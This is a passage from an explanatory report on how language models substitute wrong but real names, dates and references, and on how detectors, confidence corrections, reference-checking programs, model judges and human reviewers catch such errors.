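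| Hidden states at the end of the question | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Mistral's results were similar, with 0.92 and 0.63 for the hidden states at the end of the question.

A score of 0.69 is of little use in practice. At one setting, a detector caught 60% of the associated errors but also flagged 32% of the right answers. If 5% of a model's answers were associated errors and the rest were right, only about 9% of the flagged answers would be wrong. For unassociated errors, the detector caught 87% and flagged 7.5% of the right answers, so at the same 5% error rate, about 38% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

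### What happens inside the model

A model processes text in a series of layers. Geva and colleagues found that models recall a fact in three steps. Early layers gather what the model has learned about the person being asked about, middle layers pass this to the end of the question, and late layers pick out the answer.

Cheang and colleagues disrupted each step and measured how much the output changed. The steps that mattered for right answers also mattered for associated errors, but much less for unassociated ones. They acknowledge that the attention result follows from how they sorted the errors. But they got the same result when they corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the end of the question, which they had not used for sorting.

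They also compared the hidden states at the end of the question, using a similarity score that equals 1 when two states point in the same direction. By layer 25, the average similarity was about 0.2 both among right answers and among associated errors, but 0.5 among unassociated errors. When a model has learned little about a person, the wording of the question shapes most of the hidden state, so unassociated errors look alike and a classifier can recognise them. The associated errors, however, were scattered among the right answers.

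Training a model to decline uncertain questions had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, and it then refused 82% of new questions of that kind. But it refused only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, slightly less than the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, the refusal rate for questions that had led to such errors rose only to 33%.

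Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether the answer is true. "Mainly" is the right word, since hidden states did somewhat better than chance on associated errors. But the sorting method makes the contrast look sharper, because the associated group contains only errors that depended on the name more than the average right answer did. Any signal that tracks this dependence was bound to do badly on them.

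### Are associated errors substitutions?

Associated errors and substitutions overlap, but neither term implies the other. Cheang and colleagues tested whether an answer depended on the name in the question, and did not check whether the answer was a real item or close to the right one. If a model invents a name for a politician's wife based on information it has about him, the error could be associated, but it would not be a substitution. Many of the study's questions asked for dates, and it is less clear what would count as a neighbour of a date.

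Some substitutions are probably unassociated, meaning that they don't draw on anything the model learned about the subject. For example, when a model gives Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, an unknown person, its confidence signals may well show that it was guessing. Confidence could therefore help reveal some errors that people cannot notice.

Giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace is the harder case, because the model has learned a lot that links Obama to Chicago. The scores for associated errors are the best available guide to such substitutions, but nobody has measured how many of the 1,406 errors were substitutions like this. Both models are also far weaker than current ones.

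### Certain but wrong

A model can be certain of a wrong answer even when it is able to give the right one. Simhi and colleagues asked small Llama, Mistral and Gemma models each question several times and kept the questions that a model always answered correctly. They then placed each question in a new setting, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and looked for errors. Even with the certainty threshold set to best separate these errors from right answers, between 10% and 40% of the errors were above it.

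*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, used more ordinary prompts. A model counted as knowing the answer to a question if it was right six times out of six. With everyday wording, the models still got about 4 to 11% of such questions wrong. They were certain of the wrong answer in between 9% and 43% of those errors, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty.

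Some of the errors are clear substitutions. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt also asked for truthful and accurate responses. Mistral-7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but switched to the Pacific when given a similar instruction. These examples come without certainty scores, so the models may not have been certain of these wrong answers.

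Unless the signal is perfect, some errors will lie above any threshold, so these percentages alone do not show that confident errors are a special kind. Better evidence comes from comparing prompts. Simhi and colleagues took the questions that led to confident errors under either of two prompts and checked how many did so under both. With confidence measured by answer probability, the share was 26 to 41% on one question set, compared with 5 to 14% for randomly chosen errors. Confident errors therefore tend to recur on the same questions, and slightly rewording the prompt will often fail to expose them.

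Confidence was also a weaker sign of correctness in models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are. About 20% of the original Mistral model's errors began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-following version's errors began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.9.

In *HACK*, classifiers trained on hidden states caught more of the errors that models made with certainty than methods based on certainty or on special prompts did. Adding more of these errors to the training data helped further. Cheang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, possibly because the two studies tested different errors. *HACK* tested errors on questions that the model could answer correctly, while Cheang and colleagues did not separate these from other errors. When a model can answer a question, some trace of the right answer may remain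 in its hidden states even when it gets the question wrong. Consistent with this, shifting the hidden states towards the pattern of right answers corrected 13 to 21% of errors on questions that a model could answer, but only 5 to 7% on others.

### Errors that follow other errors

In longer texts, one error can raise the model's confidence in the next. Suppose a biography gives a scientist the wrong university and then names a professor there as her supervisor. The professor fits the university, so the model's confidence in the name may be high.

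Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy in texts by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A program based on Claude checked each claim against the web. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. In the largest model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. There were 10,900 of these later false claims and 2,858 first ones.

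A detector that flags high entropy would therefore tend to miss more of the later errors. But the comparison covers only false claims. If entropy also falls for true claims later in a text, a detector could adjust for the drop and lose little accuracy. Chakrabarti does not claim to have compared detectors directly, and the false claims include errors of every kind.

The result suggests that if a detector flags one claim in a biography, the claims right after it are worth checking even if their own scores are low.

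### Asking in different words

Rephrasing a question can expose errors that repeating it does not. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* separates semantic illusions, which rewording or another small change can correct, from confabulations, which persist. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with up to 30 rewordings of each question, several instructions and different amounts of randomness. Of the wrong answers, 62% were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. In the remaining 2%, the model never gave the right answer but expressed doubt at least once.

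The researchers then added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know". Confabulations fell to 4%, and cases with some expression of doubt rose to 32%. This is encouraging, but a question counted toward the 32% even if the model expressed doubt in only one of many attempts, so a user who asks once may still get a confident wrong answer. The instruction also left the share of semantic illusions almost unchanged, at 64%.

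Rewording does not easily remove semantic illusions either. In the typical case, Llama gave the right answer to only 13% of the rewordings and Gemma to 17%. If each of ten rewordings has a 13% chance of producing the right answer, there is a 75% chance of seeing it at least once. But most of the ten answers will still be wrong, so taking the most common one would not help, and the user would learn only that the answers disagree.

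The study also tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. The seven that detect errors through some measure of uncertainty missed, on average, 34% of the confabulations and 36% of the semantic illusions. They missed 50% of the few confabulations that remained after the invitation to express doubt. Miss rates varied very widely between methods, and they do not show how many correct answers a method flags by mistake.

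The gap in correction was much clearer. The same seven methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 2 to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations.

Of the uncertainty measures, those based on hidden states detected confabulations best. This would fit Cheang and colleagues' findings if many confabulations are guesses about things the model has barely learned. But a strong wrong association could also persist through every rewording, and the study did not separate these two cases.

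### How much do hidden states add?

Hidden states may detect errors well but add little to what the output already shows. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested for this by first building a detector from the question, the answer, its wording, token probabilities and agreement between answers, and then adding hidden states.

The study used two tasks from computer security. In the first, models had to give the identifier of a hacking technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if any identifier in it did not exist. In the second, models chose between given options. Wrong choices in the second task are closer to substitutions, because the model picks a wrong answer that someone else has supplied and made plausible.

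| Task and model | AUROC without hidden states | AUROC with hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Invented identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Invented identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| Wrong options, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.849 |
| Wrong options, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.806 |

Hidden states added almost nothing for invented identifiers, because the detector could already flag most of them from the identifier itself. This was easier because some identifiers appeared in both the training and test data. Hidden states added more for wrong options, though Llama's gain shrank from 0.060 to 0.039 when the detector was given Llama's full response instead of only the chosen option.

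Even with every signal combined, wrong options were much harder to detect than invented identifiers, but the tasks differ in too many ways for this to be a fair comparison of substitutions and inventions. The identifier task counted a real identifier for the wrong technique as correct, so its high scores do not apply to substitutions.

Some measures of hidden states also depend heavily on the subject of the question. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) put wrong numbers into answers about multiplication, historical dates and word counts, and had Llama 3.1 8B read them. When the subjects were mixed, three such measures detected the smallest errors with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.56. The scores rose to between 0.89 and 0.96 when the researchers compared each answer with copies that contained slightly different numbers.

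Someone could try the same with names, by checking whether the given director stands out from several similar ones. But Yeats and colleagues wrote the wrong numbers themselves. If a model rates the wrong director as most likely, that name might stand out just as a right answer would.

### Adding popularity to confidence

Since some wrong answers are unusually popular, popularity might help correct a model's confidence. Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate the chance that an answer is right. Its inputs were the model's confidence, the popularity of the subject, the popularity of the answer, and how often the two appear together in Wikipedia.

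They report that average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254 and calibration error from 0.356 to 0.050. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. But most of this improvement did not come from popularity. The table compares the network with isotonic regression, a standard method that learns only how often answers at each confidence level are right.

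| Method | Average confidence in wrong answers | Calibration error | Answers judged correctly as right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.765 | 0.356 | 77.1% |
| Isotonic regression, no popularity | 0.305 | 0.038 | 77.1% |
| Network with co-occurrence | 0.265 | 0.051 | 82.6% |
| Network with all three numbers | 0.254 | 0.050 | 83.7% |

Isotonic regression lowers confidence in all answers but keeps their ranking by confidence the same. Taking popularity into account changes the ranking, and the last column shows the benefit. The gain was largest for film directors, from 81.9% to 91.4%. For birthplaces, where wrong answers tended most clearly towards famous places, the figure rose only from 68.7% to 71.8%.

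The correction relies on right answers co-occurring more often than wrong ones, so it could backfire on the closest neighbours. If a model names a film's producer as its director, the two names may appear together so often that the correction raises the model's confidence.

#### Labelled data

The network needs answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. Ni and colleagues trained it separately for each model and question set, using half of the answers. On a kind of question it had not been trained on, adding co-occurrence raised the share of correct judgements only from 80.4% to 81.1%, and calibration error rose slightly. The network could help someone with a large set of marked answers to similar questions, but a person who asks a chatbot about many different things has no such set.

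#### Right answers

The correction also lowers confidence in right answers. The averages allow a rough estimate. Ni and colleagues balanced most of their sets so that half of the answers were right. If confidence is well calibrated, its average over all answers should then be about 0.5. With an average of 0.254 for wrong answers, the average $x$ for right answers follows from

$$0.5 \times 0.254 + 0.5x \approx 0.5$$

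This gives about 0.75. The same calculation for the original confidence, which was 0.356 too high on average, gives about 0.95. A user who accepts only answers with confidence above 0.8 would therefore reject many right answers after the correction. The correction may still be worthwhile, but the drop in confidence on wrong answers doesn't account for the right answers rejected.

### Dividing out popularity

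PopDebias, a method by Abdallah and colleagues, can change the answer as well as the confidence. It works on multiple-choice questions and treats each option's probability as the product of a pull towards popular options and the model's actual belief. It then tries to divide out the pull, which the paper calls a popularity prior. If option $i$ has probability $p_i$ and popularity $\text{Pop}_i$, the corrected probability is

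$$q_i = \frac{p_i w_i}{\sum_j p_j w_j}, \qquad w_i = 1 - b\,\frac{\text{Pop}_i}{\max_j \text{Pop}_j}$$

The number $b$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a model gives a famous option 60% and an obscure one 40%, their popularity scores are 1 and 0.25, and $b$ is 0.5. The weights are then 0.5 and 0.875, and multiplying them by the probabilities gives 0.30 and 0.35. After rescaling, the famous option has 46% and the obscure one 54%, so the answer changes. A last step moves all the probabilities closer together to reduce overconfidence.

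To estimate $b$, Abdallah and colleagues train a small program on about 10% of the questions, with their right answers. The program predicts how much more popular the model's choice is than the right answer, using only the options' popularity and the model's choice and confidence. Once the program is trained, PopDebias needs no right answers.

On questions where every wrong option is more popular than the right one, PopDebias raised accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on average across eight models. Telling a model about the popularity bias or asking it to reason step by step added at most 4 points. When the right option was the most popular, PopDebias still added 2.2 points.

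But the test makes a large gain easy. If every wrong option is more popular than the right one, a program that always picks the least popular option scores 100% without reading the question. Any correction that penalises popularity benefits from this. With PopDebias, the small model Qwen2.5-7B rose from 42.0% to 76.1% on one question set. The far stronger Claude 4.5 Sonnet had scored only 58.7% on the same questions, so knowledge that Qwen2.5-7B already had is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

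The result for popular right answers is also less reassuring than it looks. If Abdallah and colleagues fitted the correction separately for each version of the test, the fitting could have effectively turned it off in the version where popular options are right. Users could not choose the matching correction, because they would not know in advance which kind of question they were asking. A better test would mix questions with popular and obscure right answers, fit the correction once, and report accuracy for each group.

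## Which outside checks catch a wrong but real item?

A check can catch a wrong but real item only by comparing it with a record of what was asked for, because the wrong item also exists. Programs that check scientific references can now do this with little effort. They catch most errors but also flag many correct references. People's names are harder to check because a search may return a famous namesake.

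### A working link to the wrong paper

One of the false references that Ansari classified credits a paper on "few-shot learning" to Alex Wang and four others. It includes a link to arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. The link works but opens a real paper with a different title and authors.

An existence check that only tests whether the link works would accept this reference, but an identity check would reject it because it compares the title and authors at the link with those in the reference. Ansari points out that a reviewer who clicks on such a link may take the real paper as confirmation that the reference is correct.

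An identity check also has to start from the right record. If a model names the wrong director for a film, a reviewer can catch the error by looking up the film and finding a different name. Looking up the director instead will turn up a real person who has directed films, so the reviewer may see nothing wrong. Other details in the answer may not help, because if the model adds the wrong director's year of birth, it will match that director's record.

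Comparing a reference with its bibliographic record can't catch a wrong paper that is cited with all its details right. Someone has to open the paper and see whether it supports the claim.

### How RefChecker works

Russinovich and colleagues counted false references in conference papers with RefChecker, a free program. Russinovich, in *RefChecker*, the program's documentation, describes how it works:

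1. The program splits the reference list into entries and each entry into title, authors, year and identifiers.
2. It searches five databases of scientific papers for each work and compares the details with the record it finds.
3. It sends suspicious entries to a language model, which searches the web. An entry is suspicious if the databases don't contain it, if its link is broken, or if a link or identifier leads to a different paper. For references with at least three authors, it is also suspicious if fewer than 60% of them match.
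4. If the model finds the work, the program compares the reference with this new record and still reports an error if important details differ.

In step 3, the model has to find a page about the work itself. A mention in another paper's reference list does not count, because a false reference can appear there too. Ansari found that one of the false references had already appeared in an early version of a different paper.

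The documentation gives the example of a reference that lists Jian He instead of Kaiming He as the first author of a well-known image recognition paper. The error is easy to overlook because it combines the right surname with the first name of a co-author, Jian Sun. RefChecker classifies the paper as probably real but flags the first author as wrong. Three of the four authors match, so the wrong name alone would not trigger a web search.

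Russinovich and colleagues scanned a whole conference for about $0.04 per paper. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested RefChecker and four similar programs on 104 references from three documents. They also checked each reference by hand and found problems in 33, such as wrong titles, wrong authors or identifiers that led nowhere.

| Program | Problem references caught (of 33) | Correct references flagged (of 71) |
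|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one of the 33 problems but also flagged half of the correct references. The test was small, and 26 of the problems came from one document. The test also counted nonexistent works together with real works that had wrong details, so there is no separate catch rate for substitutions.

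Many false alarms occur because a program misreads the reference list before comparing anything. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) checked 5,514 references in survey papers on AI and could not match 939 of them. It attributes 78.5% of these failures to errors in reading the text. Only 5.1% looked like references to works that don't exist.

A name can also differ from the database entry without being wrong. RefChecker's documentation shows an error message for a reference to "Minh-Thang Luong" because the database lists the same person as "Thang Luong". A comparison strict enough to catch Jian He will also tend to flag some of these variants. Human authors make many real mistakes too. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* cites reviews that found errors in about a quarter of references in medical journals.

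### Finding the right record

An identity check can also fail because the search returns the wrong record. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that searches loosely, by title and first author's surname, and collects up to ten candidates before it compares titles, authors, years and places of publication. It doesn't restrict the search by year, because a wrong year in the reference would exclude the right paper.

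*CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) also separates the search from the comparison. Its program finds the closest real paper, and a language model then scores how well the reference matches it. If an identifier leads to a real paper with a very different title, as in Ansari's example, a model rechecks the case.

The program was tested on 792 physics references, some of which GPT-4o-mini had altered or replaced with invented ones. It correctly classified 88.9% of them as right, partly wrong or invented. The best language model working directly with web search and examples classified 83.2% correctly.

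CiteCheck's F1 score was 0.98 for invented references but only 0.82 for real papers with wrong details. This suggests that wrong details are harder to catch than invented references for programs as well as people. But many of the wrong details were changes to things such as the year or link, which are not necessarily substitutions.

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers, so the intended paper was always known, and asked for complete reference entries. The models, which could all search the web, got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct.

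About 1.0% of the details came from a different paper or the wrong version of the right one, while 1.8% were invented. Some of the wrong journals were clear neighbours of the right ones, such as *Physical Review A* in place of *Physical Review Letters*.

Rao and Callison-Burch then had a program fetch the official record for each paper and asked the models to correct their entries. This raised the share of entirely correct entries to 78.3%. The rate of new errors was 0.8%, compared with 4.8% when the models searched and used the program in a single step. The improvement may be overstated, because the same program supplied many of the answers that the researchers counted as correct.

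Automatic correction can itself create substitutions. *citecheck* (2026), which describes a different program with almost the same name, warns that "a plausible but incorrect match can silently damage a manuscript". That program shows its proposed changes before making them and leaves uncertain cases to a person.

### People who share a name

The same method can work for names in ordinary text. A program first uses entity linking, which matches the name to a record such as a Wikipedia page. It then checks a detail that distinguishes this person from the nearest neighbours.

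Some details are much more useful than others. In the MacIsaac case, a match on surname or region would not have told the two men apart. The strength of a matching detail is

$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{right person})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{neighbour})}$$

Suppose a birth year matches the right person's record 95% of the time, because records contain some mistakes, and matches a namesake of similar age 5% of the time. A match is then 19 times as likely for the right person as for the namesake. If the program initially rates the famous namesake as 20 times as likely as the lesser-known person, a match with the lesser-known person's birth year makes the two about equally likely. The program would need a second detail, such as an employer, to choose between them.

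Older linking programs often ignored such details. *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* (Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues, 2021) tested eight of them on 904 ambiguous names, such as "Michael Jordan", which can refer to the basketball player or a scientist. When the text referred to the less common item, the best program's F1 was only 0.35. Most of the wrong answers were the same ones the program gave when the sentence contained no useful clue. The programs did best on rare items with unambiguous names, so the main difficulty was rarity combined with a shared name.

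Two people who did a similar task scored about 0.96. But they chose between only two items, and the researchers had removed sentences that either person found ambiguous. The programs could choose any item, so the real gap between people and programs is probably smaller than the scores suggest.

Later systems still have trouble. *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025) found that two programs that generate a record's name favoured popular records. *Think Before You Link* (2026) reported that a leading multilingual model for text and images did much worse on rare items.

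*Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation* (2026) tested how well newer language models could distinguish between authors with the same name on about 5,000 papers. Gemini 3 Pro did best, scoring 76 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, and cost $25.01. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 67 and cost $0.43.

*Beyond coauthorship* (2026) tested whether Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet could tell if pairs of similar author names belonged to the same person. All pairs shared a surname, a first initial and at least two co-authors. Both models rated seven pairs as matches with high confidence, but one of these was Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, who are different people. The first names would have distinguished them, but the models apparently relied on the shared co-authors.

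#### When the search finds nothing or the wrong person

If the right record is missing or the search returns a famous namesake, the check can fail in several ways.

| Model's answer | What the search returns | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Right but obscure | Nothing | False alarm |
| Right but obscure | A famous namesake | False alarm, or a "correction" that creates a substitution |
| The famous namesake, wrongly | The same famous namesake | Missed error, unless the program tests a detail that separates the two |

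Published accuracy figures can omit these failures. *Focusing on Context is NICE* (2022) excluded every case in which the search had not found the right record, in order to test only the choice between candidates. A program in real use has to handle those cases too.

Stopping when a name is ambiguous can reduce such errors. *mimeo* (2026) describes a program that collects material by and about experts. It first runs a web search to check whether an expert's name fits several notable people. If so, it asks the user to choose, or stops if nobody is there to answer.

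### AI models as judges

Language models could do the comparison, but some rely more on their own knowledge than on the record. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 13 models a question, a reference answer and an answer to grade. Each model was supposed to accept the answer if it matched the reference, regardless of the model's own knowledge.

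The researchers then replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. For a question about a goalkeeper, the reference answer was Gianluigi Buffon. The plausible replacement was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and the random replacement was Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. Models graded answers that matched the reference and answers that didn't, both before and after the swap. The table shows how far accuracy fell on four question sets.

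| Judge | Drop with random replacements (percentage points) | Drop with plausible replacements (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.1 to 48.7 | 8.4 to 22.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 13.0 to 49.3 | 1.4 to 19.1 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 1.9 to 13.8 | 0 to 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 to 2.8 | 0 to 1.3 |

The models' most common error was rejecting answers that matched the new reference. On science questions with plausible replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy was 77.1%. If all its errors were of this kind, it rejected about 46% of the answers it should have accepted. A checker that makes this error could reject a right answer because it treats the neighbour as correct, even when it is given the correct record.

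Stronger instructions only partly helped GPT-4o. On one question set, they cut the drop with random replacements from 37.3 to 22.5 points. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the drop with plausible replacements on all four sets, but increased it with random replacements on three of them.

Lee and colleagues describe the problem as a fundamental limitation of model judges. Judging by the table, it seems to be mostly a problem of older models and models that don't reason first. GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference, and developers have released stronger models since. But each test supplied one short reference answer, and a real checker may have to find the relevant fact in a long document.

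### AI models that look for errors

Models judge references less accurately when they have no record to check against. *GhostCite* asked 13 models whether references were valid, and they averaged 38% accuracy, which is worse than tossing a coin. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that models such as GPT-5.2 catch many false references but also flag nearly half of the genuine ones. It reports 97.2% accuracy for CiteAudit, a program that compares references with databases and web pages.

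People evidently make substitution errors too, so outside checks can be tested on similar errors that newspapers have corrected. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) sorted 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. In 57 of them, journalists had used the wrong name for something, such as "Washington State" for "Oregon State".

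Iwamoto and colleagues then made 1,200 test texts from newspaper articles. They changed a word or number in 1,100 of them, and 500 of these changes replaced a name with another of the same type. Without outside sources, GPT-5.4 detected the changes with an F1 of 0.52 across all error types. The low score is understandable, since a model may have no way to verify the name of a company's local manager.

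They also examined 245 false answers that language models gave to questions in Japanese. In many of these, the model had replaced a name with another of the same type, for example confusing Shinzo Abe with another former prime minister. This is further evidence that substitutions are common among models' errors, although the researchers give no exact share.

Models can also miss errors when the evidence is in the text they are reading. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 contradictions in 55 scientific manuscripts. In one example, the abstract gave a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results still gave 2.25. Two open models reviewing the manuscripts mentioned 12.1% of the errors. Instructing them to cross-check the text raised this to 22.2%.

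In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a small model to keep a log of claims it still had to verify. Its reviews identified 27% of planted logical errors, compared with 21% for the best alternative.

Neither study planted substitutions, and the models were much weaker than the best current ones. The models also had to write general reviews, which leave less room to report individual errors than a list of mistakes would. Still, the results suggest that a model given all the evidence may not make every comparison. It is probably safer to extract each name, find its record and ask the model about one pair at a time.

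### Procedures for human reviewers

There seem to be no trials comparing ways for people to check AI text for substitutions, but related evidence gives some idea of what might work.

#### Looking up every name

Looking up every name should catch the most substitutions, because reviewers don't need to know the right answer or suspect an error. The transcriptionists who compared dictated notes with a recording removed about nine in ten of the serious errors. In the procedure described in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), when a program finds no work similar to a reference, a person searches the web and then checks the cited pages in the journal volume or conference proceedings.

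The main drawback of looking up every reference is the time it takes, which a program can reduce. Suppose a paper has 40 references, one of them wrong, and each lookup takes two minutes. Looking up all of them would take 80 minutes. At the rates Badalova and Mayr measured, RefChecker would almost certainly flag the wrong reference, along with about 20 correct ones. Looking up only the flagged references would take about 42 minutes, roughly half as long.

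#### Answering before reading

Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they see the model's. This might help because people who missed "Moses" in the reading experiments could often name Noah when asked directly. Answering first makes reviewers recall who the name should be, rather than judge whether the given name seems to fit.

The closest test is the Seoul study, where doctors wrote their own notes before they edited AI drafts. But the study had no comparison group that edited the drafts first, and it did not measure how often doctors rejected correct statements. Writing notes first also uses up much of the time that an AI draft is supposed to save.

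For long texts, a program could replace the names with blanks for the reviewer to fill in from a source. This would avoid having to guess which facts the text will mention, but nobody seems to have tested it.

#### Highlighting doubtful names

Highlighting takes little time, but it may mainly make people more suspicious, as capital letters seemed to do in Kamas and colleagues' experiments. In those experiments, the capitals also always marked the right place to look.

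A program that highlights names based on the model's confidence will often highlight correct ones. Cheang and colleagues tested one such detector on strongly associated errors. If 5% of all names were errors of this kind, only about one in eleven of the names it highlighted would be wrong. A reviewer might also be more likely to trust the wrong names it missed, because they weren't highlighted.

Highlighting rare names has a different weakness. If a model replaces an obscure director with a famous one, the program will not highlight the famous name. Highlighting answers about rare subjects, such as little-known films, would be better, however famous the answer is.
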